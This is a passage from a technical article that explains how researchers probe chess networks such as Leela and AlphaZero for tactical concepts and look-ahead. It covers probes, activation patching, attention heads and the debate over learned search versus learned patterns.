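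The middle layers may still do useful work while the ratings plateau. A layer can gather information about later moves on squares where the policy head does not yet use it, which leaves the readout's rating unchanged. The ratings measure how much of the network's computation is in a form the policy head can use.

### Are the intermediate moves real?

In normal use, the network never plays a move from these readouts, because layers 11 to 14 always run after layer 10. Training rewards only the final output, so layer 10 doesn't have to store its information in a form that the policy head can use. A readout that ranks a sacrifice first might therefore reflect a real stage in the network's choice, or it might be an artefact of applying the policy head to vectors it does not fit.

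In the tournament, the readouts gained rating points at every layer and reached 1670 at layer 13, so they cannot be mostly noise. But a rating measures average play over thousands of positions, and a readout rated 1356 still makes many mistakes. It may also find some correct moves by chance.

The risk grows when researchers look for a correct move at any of the 14 intermediate layers. If each layer picked one of 30 legal moves independently and at random, there would be a 38 percent chance that at least one layer picked the correct first move. For a solution with two player moves, the chance that some layer found both would be only 1.5 percent, which is a good reason to score full lines. These figures are only a rough guide, because real readouts are not random and neighbouring layers often agree. If some layers favour checks and captures in general, they will solve more puzzles by luck,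 because such moves are so often the solution.

The median entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the moves, changes little from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the intermediate policies are meaningful preferences. But steady entropy is also consistent with the policy head misreading the intermediate vectors, because a head that misreads a vector can still produce a confident answer.

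They also applied the lens to four other Leela networks with 10 or 15 layers and different widths. In all four, they found correct solutions that disappeared in later layers, so T82 is probably not a special case. This comparison does not test the lens itself, since any flaw in the method would affect all the networks.

Ranks can also mislead, because a move can rise when only a competing move's logit has changed. In the invented example with logits of 2 for a king move, 1 for a sacrifice and 0 for a pawn capture, a layer that lowers the king move's logit to 0.5 puts the sacrifice first, even though the sacrifice's logit is still 1. Litman avoids this in Maia-3 by recording when a move's own logit passes 75 percent of its final value. This works for moves that the network ends up playing, but not for a sacrifice that the last layers reject, because its final logit is low.

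A readout from a later layer is less likely to be an artefact. In 62.8 percent of the 7,901 forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected for their look-ahead tests, the readout still solves the puzzle after the last attention step. Between that point and the policy head, the lens leaves out only the final feed-forward step and the biases of the normalisation that follows.

However, that last step is unusually large. The size of the feed-forward output rises sharply in layer 14, and the layer as a whole adds 598 rating points. Part of the layer's output may be a correction that is similar in every position and needed by the policy head. Setting it to zero would then distort every readout, even one taken just before the end. Researchers could test this by replacing the missing output with its average over many positions. If the sacrifices still ranked first, the final step would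 have to be lowering their rank because of something specific to those positions.

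## Probing for threats, checks and material

The logit lens shows which move a layer's activations favour, but not which facts about the position they contain. To rank the knight sacrifice on g6 first for the right reason, a network needs to represent that the knight can give check, that the pawn can take the knight, and that the rook can then reach h4. Researchers look for such facts with probes, small models trained to predict a fact from a network's activations.

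### How a linear probe works

The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = *w* · *z* + *b*

Here *z* contains all the activations of one layer for one position, *w* contains the weights and *b* is a constant. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether the player can give check, another function turns the sum into a probability. Researchers use a chess program to compute the correct answers for many thousands of positions. They then fit *w* and *b* on some of the positions, without changing the network, and score the probe on the rest.

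McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used two scores for their probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. For numerical facts they used r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose three positions have threat scores of 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The probe's squared errors add up to 2, and those from always guessing 2 add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. For yes-or-no facts, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions and calculated the score as twice the accuracy minus one. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time scores 0.9, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

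A probe's high score means little without comparison to a second probe on the raw input, which shows how much the network's layers contributed. Every fact about a position follows from the board, which the network receives as input, so the layers can't add information but can make it easier to read off. A linear probe could in principle compute material from the raw input, because material is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board. Whether a rook gives check depends on the combination of the rook's square, the king's square and every square between them, which a weighted sum of separate piece locations generally can't express.

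An untrained network with random weights is another useful control. AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers and each of its main layers produces 16,384, so even random mixtures of the input give a probe more numbers to fit with. If a probe scores as well on the random network, training contributed nothing to its score. McGrath and colleagues probed the network at many stages from initialisation onwards, so the earliest stages provide this control. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit just any target.

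Even if a fact passes these controls, the network may not use it to choose a move. The probe may have found a different fact that usually occurs with the intended one, or the network may use the fact in its value head but not in its policy. To find out, researchers have to change the fact and see whether the output changes. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is hard in chess. If a queen shields its king from an attacking piece, for example, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so both facts change together. Researchers can change the activations directly, but this may produce a state that never occurs in normal use.

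### Tactical facts in AlphaZero's layers

The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied is convolutional, unlike Leela's transformer. It has 20 blocks of layers, and each convolution combines information only from a square and its immediate neighbours. They trained it for a million steps of self-play and probed it on positions from human games.

McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their 209 concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine that evaluates a position by adding up hand-written terms for features such as material, king safety and threats. These terms were counted separately for each side and phase of the game. They wrote simple rules for the other 116 concepts, including forks, pins and available checks. The table shows how well probes could decode the concepts closest to tactics at different depths of the trained network.

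| Concept | What it measures | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Available check | Whether a side can give check | Rises over the early layers |
| Queen capture | Whether the opponent could take the player's queen | Rises over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give mate at once if the player passed | Rises throughout the network |
| Threats (Stockfish) | A score for undefended pieces, pawn attacks and similar threats | Peaks early, then drops sharply |
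| Material (Stockfish) | Piece values, adjusted for the phase of the game | Peaks early, then drops sharply |

The layer depths at which threats become decodable in a convolutional network don't apply to Leela. Convolution takes several layers to carry information about a bishop across the board, so distant threats become decodable later than close ones. Leela uses attention, which can connect any two squares in a single layer.

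The drop for material is consistent with the later layers giving material less weight, which would make sacrifices easier to choose, but the probes can't show this. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either discard the information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A simpler measure, the difference in piece values, even becomes easier to decode in later layers.

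The scores also depend on the probe. McGrath and colleagues penalised large weights, which forces a probe to rely on a small part of the 16,384 activations. If the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies, such a probe may learn only the most common squares. This could partly explain why Stockfish's threat score was fairly hard to decode, while the more specific queen captures and mate threats were easy. Another reason may be that AlphaZero values the various threats differently from Stockfish.

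The errors of the probe that predicted Stockfish's total evaluation from layer 10 are more informative than its score. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated much more favourably for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out such captures because its search handles them separately. AlphaZero's activations seem to account for the capture before it happens. A network needs to do something similar to judge a sacrifice, although an immediate queen capture is much easier to account for than a mate two turns later.

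### When these facts appear in training

Many concepts became easier to decode starting at about 32,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish terms at each stage of training. Material began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) followed from about 32,000. These results are correlations with the network's evaluation of positions and do not cover its policy.

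Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, found a similar order in AlphaZero's games. Before seeing the other results, he looked at random samples of 100 games between successive versions. In his view, AlphaZero misjudged material in complex positions after 16,000 training steps but evaluated it well after 32,000. The 64,000-step version made attacks and long-term sacrifices that the 32,000-step version underestimated. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero sometimes accepted these sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material. It therefore seems to have learned first to value pieces, then to sacrifice them for an attack, and then to recognise when such an attack fails. This is one expert's impression, and AlphaZero normally plays with search, so the policy network may not have followed the same order.

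### Concept vectors from better and worse lines

Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new ones by comparing the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They assumed that the chosen line was better because of some concept, and that this concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. To find the direction, they solved the following problem:

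minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step of the lines

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at the same step of the chosen and the rejected line. The norm ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and minimising it pushes most entries to zero. If the chosen line gives activations (3, 1) and the rejected line gives (1, 2), the vector (1, 0) meets the condition because it gives 3 for the first line and 1 for the second. They reversed the inequality to find concepts that a good line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. A single pair of lines allows many solutions, so they added rejected lines that branched off at several depths.

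The positions came from AlphaZero's own games and included only those in which the final network and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. Schut and colleagues then tested whether each concept was teachable. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept and checked whether it chose the final network's moves more often in other such positions. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. They removed 27.1 percent of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games did not describe them better than activations from human games did.

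They also tested whether such vectors affect the policy, which McGrath and colleagues had not done. For this they used vectors for known strategic themes, such as open files and knight outposts, and mixed each vector into the activations:

new *z* = (1 − α)*z* + αβ(‖*z*‖/‖*v*‖)*v*

Mixing in more of the vector could help the policy solve more puzzles on the same theme. The best setting for β was 0.01, which made the added vector at most 1 percent as long as the original activations. Mixing also multiplied the original activations by 1 − α, so part of the effect could come from shrinking them. But shrinking alone would not explain why more accurate vectors produced larger gains.

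### The grandmaster test

Four leading grandmasters, including Kramnik, tried to learn the new concepts. Each first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if the move matched AlphaZero's and the written reasoning was sound. The reported percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

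| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but the sample is small and there was no control group that solved both sets without seeing the lines, so the second set may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied between puzzles.

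Some of the concepts involved giving up material or playing on with less of it. The clearest example is a queen sacrifice in a concept about improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a black pawn to h6, which weakens Black's king. In one variation, White later gives up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, then continues to develop. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. Chess writers would call this a real sacrifice, the kind that puzzle sets mostly lack. But it occurs only in that variation, and the grandmaster had to find the bishop move that prepares it, not the sacrifice itself.

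Another concept combined extra space with less material. In one of its puzzles, White is a pawn down and AlphaZero advances the pawns near its own king instead of trying to win the pawn back. Positions with this concept also tended to score lower on king safety.

In a third case, the grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop on h7 for an attack that leads only to a draw, while AlphaZero kept the advantage with a quiet pawn move. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the sacrifice "too emotional". AlphaZero chose all these moves with search, so they don't show what its policy would have played alone. Schut and colleagues also did not show that any vector represents sacrifices as such.

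### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled concepts or pairs of lines. They approximate each activation vector *x* as a sum of learned directions:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and its coefficient *f* measures how active the feature is in the current position. Training keeps most coefficients at zero, so only a few features describe any one position. Researchers try to work out what a feature represents by looking at the positions that activate it most.

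*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen et al., 2024) applied dictionary learning to small language models trained on chess and Othello. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, the chess features accurately recovered facts about the board, such as where the pieces stand. A network needs such facts for every move, not just tactical ones.

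*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) trained autoencoders on Leela's activations from better and worse lines of play, much as Schut and colleagues contrasted lines. One feature seemed to represent rook threats. In one position it was active where a rook could move to check the king, and in another where a rook could take a knight. A second feature seemed to be related to protecting pieces and finding a safe place for the king. Poupart describes the examples as cherry-picked, so we can't tell from them how consistently the features follow these concepts.

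Monroe and colleagues applied a related method to Maia-3, using a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce what the feed-forward steps compute from sparse features. Many of its 8,192 features correspond to forks, pins and other tactical patterns. Because the network keeps one vector for each square, they could also see where each feature was active. The tactical features were most active on the squares involved in the tactic. They published examples for the first 20 features of each layer rather than selecting the best ones. But the examples include only the positions where a feature is most active, so a feature that looks like a fork detector may also respond weakly to many other arrangements.

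*Playing Dumb* (2026) trained autoencoders on the feed-forward steps of Maia-2, an earlier human-imitating network with two transformer blocks, and obtained 16,384 features for each block. For each of 93 labelled chess concepts, it looked for the feature that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it. With so many features, the best one can score well partly by chance, so its score is convincing only on new positions. The autoencoders worked on an average over the network's eight tokens, which makes it harder to tell where on the board a tactic takes place. The paper then used features from the second block to steer the network's play, which is a more direct test of whether they affect its moves than matching them to labels.

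### From ingredients to a sacrifice

Together, these studies make it likely that chess networks represent many of the facts a sacrifice depends on, including available checks, capturable pieces, pins and king safety. In the knight example, however, these facts don't distinguish a sound sacrifice from an unsound one. A probe for available checks would produce the same output if an extra black bishop guarded h4 and made the sacrifice fail.

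McGrath and colleagues' probe for mate threats would not help either. It tests whether the opponent could mate the player immediately, but the sacrifice depends on the player being able to mate after the opponent's reply. Material would not reveal the sacrifice, because the knight is still on the board when the network chooses its move.

A probe for the later moves themselves would test the missing part more directly, but finding those moves in the activations would not explain why the model chooses a move. Sandmann and colleagues could decode later moves of the correct line even in forgotten puzzles, where Leela's policy prefers a different move.

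## Testing whether the network uses the moves that follow a sacrifice

If the network ranks the knight sacrifice on g6 first because the rook can later give mate on h4, removing the network's information about h4 should make the sacrifice less likely. Probes can't test this because they read activations without changing them. Jenner and colleagues therefore combined a probe with experiments that change activations while the network runs.

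Their results bear on three claims. The weakest is that the activations contain information about later moves. A stronger claim is that this information affects which move the network ranks first. The strongest is that the network runs a general search, comparing several lines by a procedure that also works in unfamiliar positions. Jenner uses "look-ahead" to mean representing and using later moves along a single line, and says the paper does not show that the network searches.

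The policy head computes a move's logit from the vectors of its source and target squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore started their experiments from the guess that earlier layers also store information about a later move on that move's source and target squares. For the rook's move in the knight example, these are d4 and h4.

### Altering the board

Activation patching compares the original puzzle with an altered ("corrupted") version in which the correct move no longer works. Ideally, the alteration makes the sacrifice fail for a reason that simple rules of thumb would miss. An enemy pawn attacking the square where the first move lands would usually be too obvious.

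To find good alterations automatically, a program generated a few hundred legal boards for each puzzle. On each board it added one pawn, removed one pawn, or moved one other piece to an empty square. It kept the boards that met three conditions:

- T82 gives the original best move a probability below 10 percent.
- In the weaker network, which had also filtered the puzzles, the log-odds of that move fall by no more than 0.2.
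- T82's value head does not rate the position much better for the player than before. The gap between the probabilities of winning and losing may grow by at most 0.1.

The last condition excludes boards on which the sacrifice drops in rank only because a better move has become available, such as capturing an undefended queen. The program then chose the remaining board that changed the weaker network's policy least.

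In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8. For instance, an extra pawn there would block the rook's check without preventing the first two moves.

### Patching one square at a time

To measure how much the network depends on one square at one layer, a program does the following:

1. It runs T82 on the altered board and stores every square's vector after every layer.
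2. It starts a second run on the original board.
3. After the chosen layer, it replaces the vector of the chosen square with the stored vector from the altered board.
4. It lets the remaining layers run as usual and records how far the log-odds of the correct move have fallen.

With 64 squares and 15 layers, this makes 960 possible interventions for each puzzle.

The input for h4 is the same on both boards. If patching h4 after layer 10 changes the output, attention must already have moved information about the altered square to h4, and the later layers must use that information.

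In the knight puzzle, patching h6 has the largest effect in an early layer, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 matters most in the late ones. The averages over all the puzzles show the same order. h6 matters early because it is the only square altered in the input, and g6 matters late because the policy head computes the knight's move partly from that square. The architecture does not require h4 to matter in the middle layers.

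After layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowers the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, with a margin of 0.04. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares (all except the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves). These maxima averaged 0.55. If the correct move starts at a probability of 50 percent, a drop of 1.88 in log-odds lowers it to 13 percent, while a drop of 0.55 lowers it to 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because it uses the most influential of the 61 squares in each puzzle, whereas the third-move square is fixed in advance.

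The source squares of the first and third moves matter much less than their target squares, and Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The opponent's reply also has little effect, even when it lands on a different square from those two moves. The researchers suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to need much calculation. Another possible reason is that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. For example, losing the information about the pawn's capture on g6 wouldn't be expected to make the network rate the knight's move lower.

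The effects vary widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In episode 38.3 of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect at all, while in others a small intervention reduces a probability of 50 or 60 percent to about 10 percent or less. The effects are generally much stronger when the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as it does when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece there. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore better for sacrifices than for the other tactics in the set.

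Patching shows that later layers depend on information stored at h4, but not what that information is. The vector could represent the rook's move itself, or only that the h-file is open.

### One attention weight in layer 12

Only attention moves information between squares, so at least one head must carry the information stored at h4 towards g6 or the knight's starting square. To find such heads, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect.

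In 29.8 percent of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights has the first move's target as its query and the third move's target as its key. In the knight example, this weight determines how much information moves from h4 to g6. If all weights were equally likely to be the largest, this one would be the largest in about 0.02 percent of puzzles.

Jenner and colleagues then set this one weight to zero (zero ablation) and left the rest of the network unchanged. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. As a control, they kept this weight and set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together, which had a much smaller effect.

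The head's position in the network also fits this explanation, because the third-move square is important in layers 10 and 11, and the first-move square becomes important instead after layer 12.

These results have two limits. In most puzzles the fall was smaller than 1.5, so either other heads carry the same information or the network doesn't need it there. And in puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, the 4,095 other weights instead matter more than the single one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different function in those positions. The evidence for a route from the third move back to the first is therefore strongest for sacrifices and exchanges.

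They repeated the tests with the value head, measuring the log-odds of winning, and found much the same pattern. One would expect this because the two heads share layers.

### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

L12H12 brings information about a later move back to the first one. The network also has to work out what the later move would achieve for that information to be useful. Jenner and colleagues looked for this calculation in heads whose attention weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a rook head, for example, a square mostly takes in information from squares a rook's move away. The researchers inspected attention patterns and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers.

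If the third move puts a rook on h4, rook heads could pass on what a rook there would attack. To test this, the researchers set to zero all the attention weights in rook heads that carry information from h4 to other squares, except the weight to d4, where the rook starts. They spared that weight so that the network could still represent the move itself. For a rook, this removes about 1,800 weights, compared with the single weight removed in L12H12.

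The test used only puzzles with more than three moves, where the third move still has consequences to work out. The knight puzzle ends in mate on the third move, so it only illustrates the method. Zeroing the weights lowered the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles tested. Zeroing the same kind of weights in heads for other pieces had little effect, as did using a random square in place of the third move's target.

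The two controls make it unlikely that the network was simply damaged by losing so many weights. They also show that both the type of piece and the square matter. But the same heads operate in every position and probably have simpler uses. The network could use information about what a rook on h4 would attack as part of a stored attacking pattern, without representing the pawn capture that comes first.

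### A probe for the third move

Patching and ablation show where important information is, but not that it specifies the rook's move to h4. To test for the move itself, Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of squares. Its form imitates the way L12H12 matches a query with a key. For each square *y*, apart from a learned constant, it computes

score(*y*) = (U*h*_*y*) · (V*h*_*t*),

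where *h*_*y* is the vector of square *y* and *h*_*t* is the vector of the first move's target. U and V are learned matrices that reduce the 768 numbers of each vector to 32. A softmax over the 64 squares turns the scores into probabilities for the target of the third move.

As an example with invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 32, suppose V turns the vector of g6 into (1, 1), and U turns the vectors of h4, e1 and a7 into (2, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The scores for h4, e1 and a7 are then 3, 1 and 0. If these three squares were the only options, the probe would give h4 a probability of 84 percent.

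A second probe of the same form then predicts the source square of the third move from the vector of that move's target square. This probe uses the correct target square during training and the first probe's prediction during testing.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy mostly rises through the layers and peaks at 92 percent, plus or minus one point, after layer 12. They report this figure both for the target square and for the whole move. The same probe on a copy of T82 with random weights reaches only 15 percent, so most of the accuracy depends on what T82 learned in training.

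This high figure applies only to the filtered puzzles, which T82 solves and which have a single third move to find. The random copy is also a fairly weak control. If the third move is already legal in the puzzle's starting position, a probe might predict it because T82 represents it as a strong immediate threat, without connecting it to the sacrifice. Testing the probe only on puzzles where the third move is illegal at the start would rule out this explanation.

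Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would not convince him of any particular mechanism. He also described an attempt to connect the probe to the output by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often made the network play worse, but so did other changes of similar size. The team also had no result in which adding such a direction made the network switch moves. So the probe supports the claim that the activations specify later moves, and the patching and ablation experiments support the claim that information on the squares of these moves affects the choice. No experiment has yet changed the decoded rook move into another move and made the network choose the first move that would fit it.

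Sandmann and colleagues found similar patterns in all three tests on forgotten puzzles, where the network drops the correct move before the output, but the interventions had smaller effects.

### Different kinds of line

Cruz repeated and extended these experiments in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorting the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each puzzle's label has one digit per move, and moves that land on the same square share a digit. The knight sacrifice is labeled 112 because White's knight and Black's pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands elsewhere.

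| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's target | Heads with a clear patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent replies on the square the player just moved to, and the player continues elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves go to different squares | Weaker | None |
| 122 | The player's second move goes to the square of the opponent's reply | Weakest | None |
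| 111 | All three moves go to the same square | Not separable from the first move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

Patching L12H12 in the 112 puzzles reduced the log-odds by 0.73, the largest effect of any single head in this comparison. This head also matters more when the line ends in mate. The heads in layer 11 are harder to interpret, because zeroing individual attention weights in them had little effect in the longer puzzles that Cruz examined.

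The patterns rank in the same order in five-move lines. Patching the fifth move's target has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and very little in 11233 puzzles. An 11223 line can contain two sacrifices in a row, where the opponent captures a piece on one square and another on a second before the decisive move is played to a third. In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 links the fifth move's target directly to the targets of the first and third moves.

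Cruz concludes from this that the network uses the same mechanism at different points in a line, as long as the moves have the right pattern. Some puzzle sets do not fit this conclusion. In the 12334 set, L12H12 mostly links the third move to the first, although the hypothesis predicts that the fifth move should dominate. Cruz's data also cover only patterns with at least 50 puzzles.

Other heads become more important in some longer lines. L12H17 mainly connects the third move to the first in certain five-move puzzles, and it is more important when the line does not end in mate. L13H3 has a similar but weaker role. The network therefore seems to have several ways of connecting later moves to the first, and the type of tactic determines which matters most.

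According to the paper's summary, the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. This counts both sides' moves, so the line contains four moves by the player and three replies. In a set of about 2,200 puzzles of this length, patching the target of the seventh move had a small effect, which varied between patterns. Cruz's probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. There is therefore good evidence that the network uses the third move, while the evidence for the fifth depends on the pattern, and the seventh is close to the limit of what these methods can detect.

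In 12345 puzzles, Cruz's probe identifies the target squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching these squares has no strong direct effect on the first move. The probe's accuracy is usually highest after layer 13. The network may still use the replies indirectly, for example by including them in its representation of the player's next move. Or the replies may be by-products that have little influence on the choice of first move.

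### When two lines compete

The tests so far each follow one correct line, but a search would also have to compare that line with alternatives. Cruz looked for positions in which T82 gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. The later moves of both lines had to have probabilities of at least 70 percent, and the two first and two third moves had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded lines that end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

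In these puzzles, patching the target of the third move in one line often raised the log-odds of the first move in the other line. For example, if one line began with a rook sacrifice and the other with a knight sacrifice, disrupting the follow-up to the rook sacrifice would often make the knight sacrifice more likely. The effects were smaller than in single-line puzzles, and the four pattern groups shown in detail contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

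Cruz takes the result as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result does suggest that the network represents later moves in both lines at once, but the layers could still assess the two lines separately and never compare them. Lowering the logit of one move always raises the log-odds of all the others, so the final softmax would produce the same result. Changes in each move's logit would be more informative. If disrupting one line left the logit of the other first move unchanged, the comparison would be happening only in the softmax.

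Cruz's analysis of L12H12 suggests that the network assesses the two lines separately. When both lines have the 112 pattern, the head links each line's third move to that line's first move, with no clear connection between the lines.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reaches a similar conclusion for BT4, the larger successor to T82. The paper replaces every attention and feed-forward step with sparse features, then removes individual features and records how the probability of a given move changes. The important features and their connections form a separate graph for each candidate move. These graphs run largely in parallel, and the important information gathers on each move's source and target squares through the layers. The paper attributes this to the design of the policy head.

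In one example, White can mate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move 28.8 percent, less than the 35.8 percent it gives a pawn capture on g7. An exhaustive search just one move ahead would find the mate, so the example is hard to reconcile with a thorough search. The network may still search partially or unreliably.

An informal experiment by Jenner's team offers some evidence in the other direction. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack, disrupting one of them left the network's evaluation of the position high. Disrupting both lowered it by more than the sum of the separate effects. This would be expected if the network took the better of two lines, since either would be enough to win. The team did not publish the experiment, because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically in large numbers.

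### The case for learned patterns

The pseudonymous writer p.b. disputed Jenner and colleagues' interpretation in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). According to p.b., the network could have learned patterns that span several moves. The argument first came up in the comments on Jenner's post about the paper, where p.b. used the knight sacrifice to explain it.

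A network might learn that a knight's move to g6 often works when the black king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first, it would sometimes play the move where it fails. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can return to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would still need information about h4, so patching that square would lower the sacrifice's probability in the same way. It would differ from a network with a general procedure only in positions that training had not prepared it for. If no training game had included a bishop blocking this mate, the network would probably play the sacrifice even when a bishop could block, whereas a general procedure would find the bishop's move.

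Jenner replied that patterns and general procedures form a continuum. A network could learn the sacrifice for these exact squares, for the mirrored position as well, for other pieces that capture on g6, or for rook mates on any file, each pattern more general than the last. He saw the attention heads as evidence for mechanisms that work across a broad range of positions. Cruz's finding that L12H12 behaves similarly at different points in a line also supports a fairly general mechanism, though one tied to particular patterns of squares.

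To test the network on less familiar positions, p.b. collected 193,704 composed chess problems from the website of the German problem association Schwalbe. Composers design them to be hard to guess, and their positions often look unlike those in real games. Of these problems, 54,424 had ordinary rules and a solution that Stockfish confirmed, and 1,895 had only one winning move. Of those 1,895, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

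Leela's network ranked the correct first move first in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. The post then compared the solved and unsolved problems in three ways:

- **Length of the mate.** If the network found mates by calculating, longer ones should be harder. It solved the longer ones more often.
- **Predicted chance of winning.** In the mates it solved, the value head gave White a winning probability of about 40 percent on average, whatever the length. In the mates it failed, the average was about 30 percent.
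- **Material.** Even in solved problems, the predicted winning probability fell to around zero when White was far behind in material.

The last two results are stronger evidence against look-ahead than the others. A program that had found a forced mate would predict a near-certain win, however much material it had given up. In these problems, the network often seems to have picked the right move without representing the win that justifies it.

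The result on length is weaker evidence. The post suggests that shorter problems may have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves for the clever idea. If so, comparing problems by length also compares them by how natural the first move looks. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, which are not composed, BT4 does worse as the mates get longer.

In the comments, Jenner argued that many of the problems were too hard, and that the network might often choose the right first move because it looked natural, without representing why it won. He and his colleagues had used their weaker-network filter to try to exclude such cases. The writer had considered a similar filter but expected critics to object that it would select problems that networks are bad at. Neither Jenner nor the writer reported running the winning-probability test on the filtered Lichess puzzles. On those puzzles,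 the interventions that lowered the probability of the correct move also lowered the predicted chance of winning, so the two outputs depend on some of the same information.

The post concludes that deliberate calculation can't account for a substantial part of the network's success, but that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would fit the results. Jenner objected to ruling out a substantial role for look-ahead on the basis of such unusual problems. But he thought it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He had also informally observed that the mechanisms from the paper were much rarer in random positions than in the selected puzzles.

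The evidence so far suggests that T82 represents later moves in many tactical puzzles, and that information on the squares of those moves affects its choice, most clearly when the first move is a sacrifice. The experiments do not establish that T82 performs a general search, because a network with a large collection of flexible patterns would produce much the same results if those patterns depended on the squares that pieces need to reach later.

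Separating the two explanations would require controlling what the network saw in training. One of p.b.'s suggestions was to train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but to leave one type of mating attack out of the mate-prediction data. A network that could follow its own moves to the final position should still recognise the mate. Jenner expected the network to pass this test for a very narrow type of attack. He was much less sure about a broad type, such as all mates along the king's home rank, but still thought a pass was plausible if both predictions came from very simple heads on a shared network.

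## Testing whether a preference for safe play makes the network drop correct moves

In some of the puzzles that T82 fails, the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but loses its place before the output. In most of these forgotten puzzles, the correct move is a check or a capture, and T82 ends up choosing a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspect the cause is a safety prior, a learned general preference for moves that protect the player's own king and limit the opponent's threats. Such a preference would be right in most positions of ordinary games, except the few where the player should give up a piece. They first measured whether the later layers favour safer moves than the earlier ones. Then they changed the activations to weaken this tendency and counted how many correct moves returned to first place.

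### Measuring which moves a layer favours

Their measure, concept preference, uses the same Stockfish 8 terms as the AlphaZero probes, scored in hundredths of a pawn. For a term *c* and a legal move *m*, a program computes how much the move changes the score:

Δc(*m*) = c(position after *m*) − c(position before *m*)

It then averages these changes over all legal moves, weighting each move by its probability at layer ℓ:

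Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(*m*) · Δc(*m*)

Here π_ℓ(*m*) is the probability that the logit lens gives move *m* at layer ℓ. The result is the average change in the term for a player who samples moves from these probabilities.

A positive change always favours the player to move, so a positive change in the term that scores the opponent's threats means that the opponent threatens less. The table uses invented numbers for a position with three legal moves.

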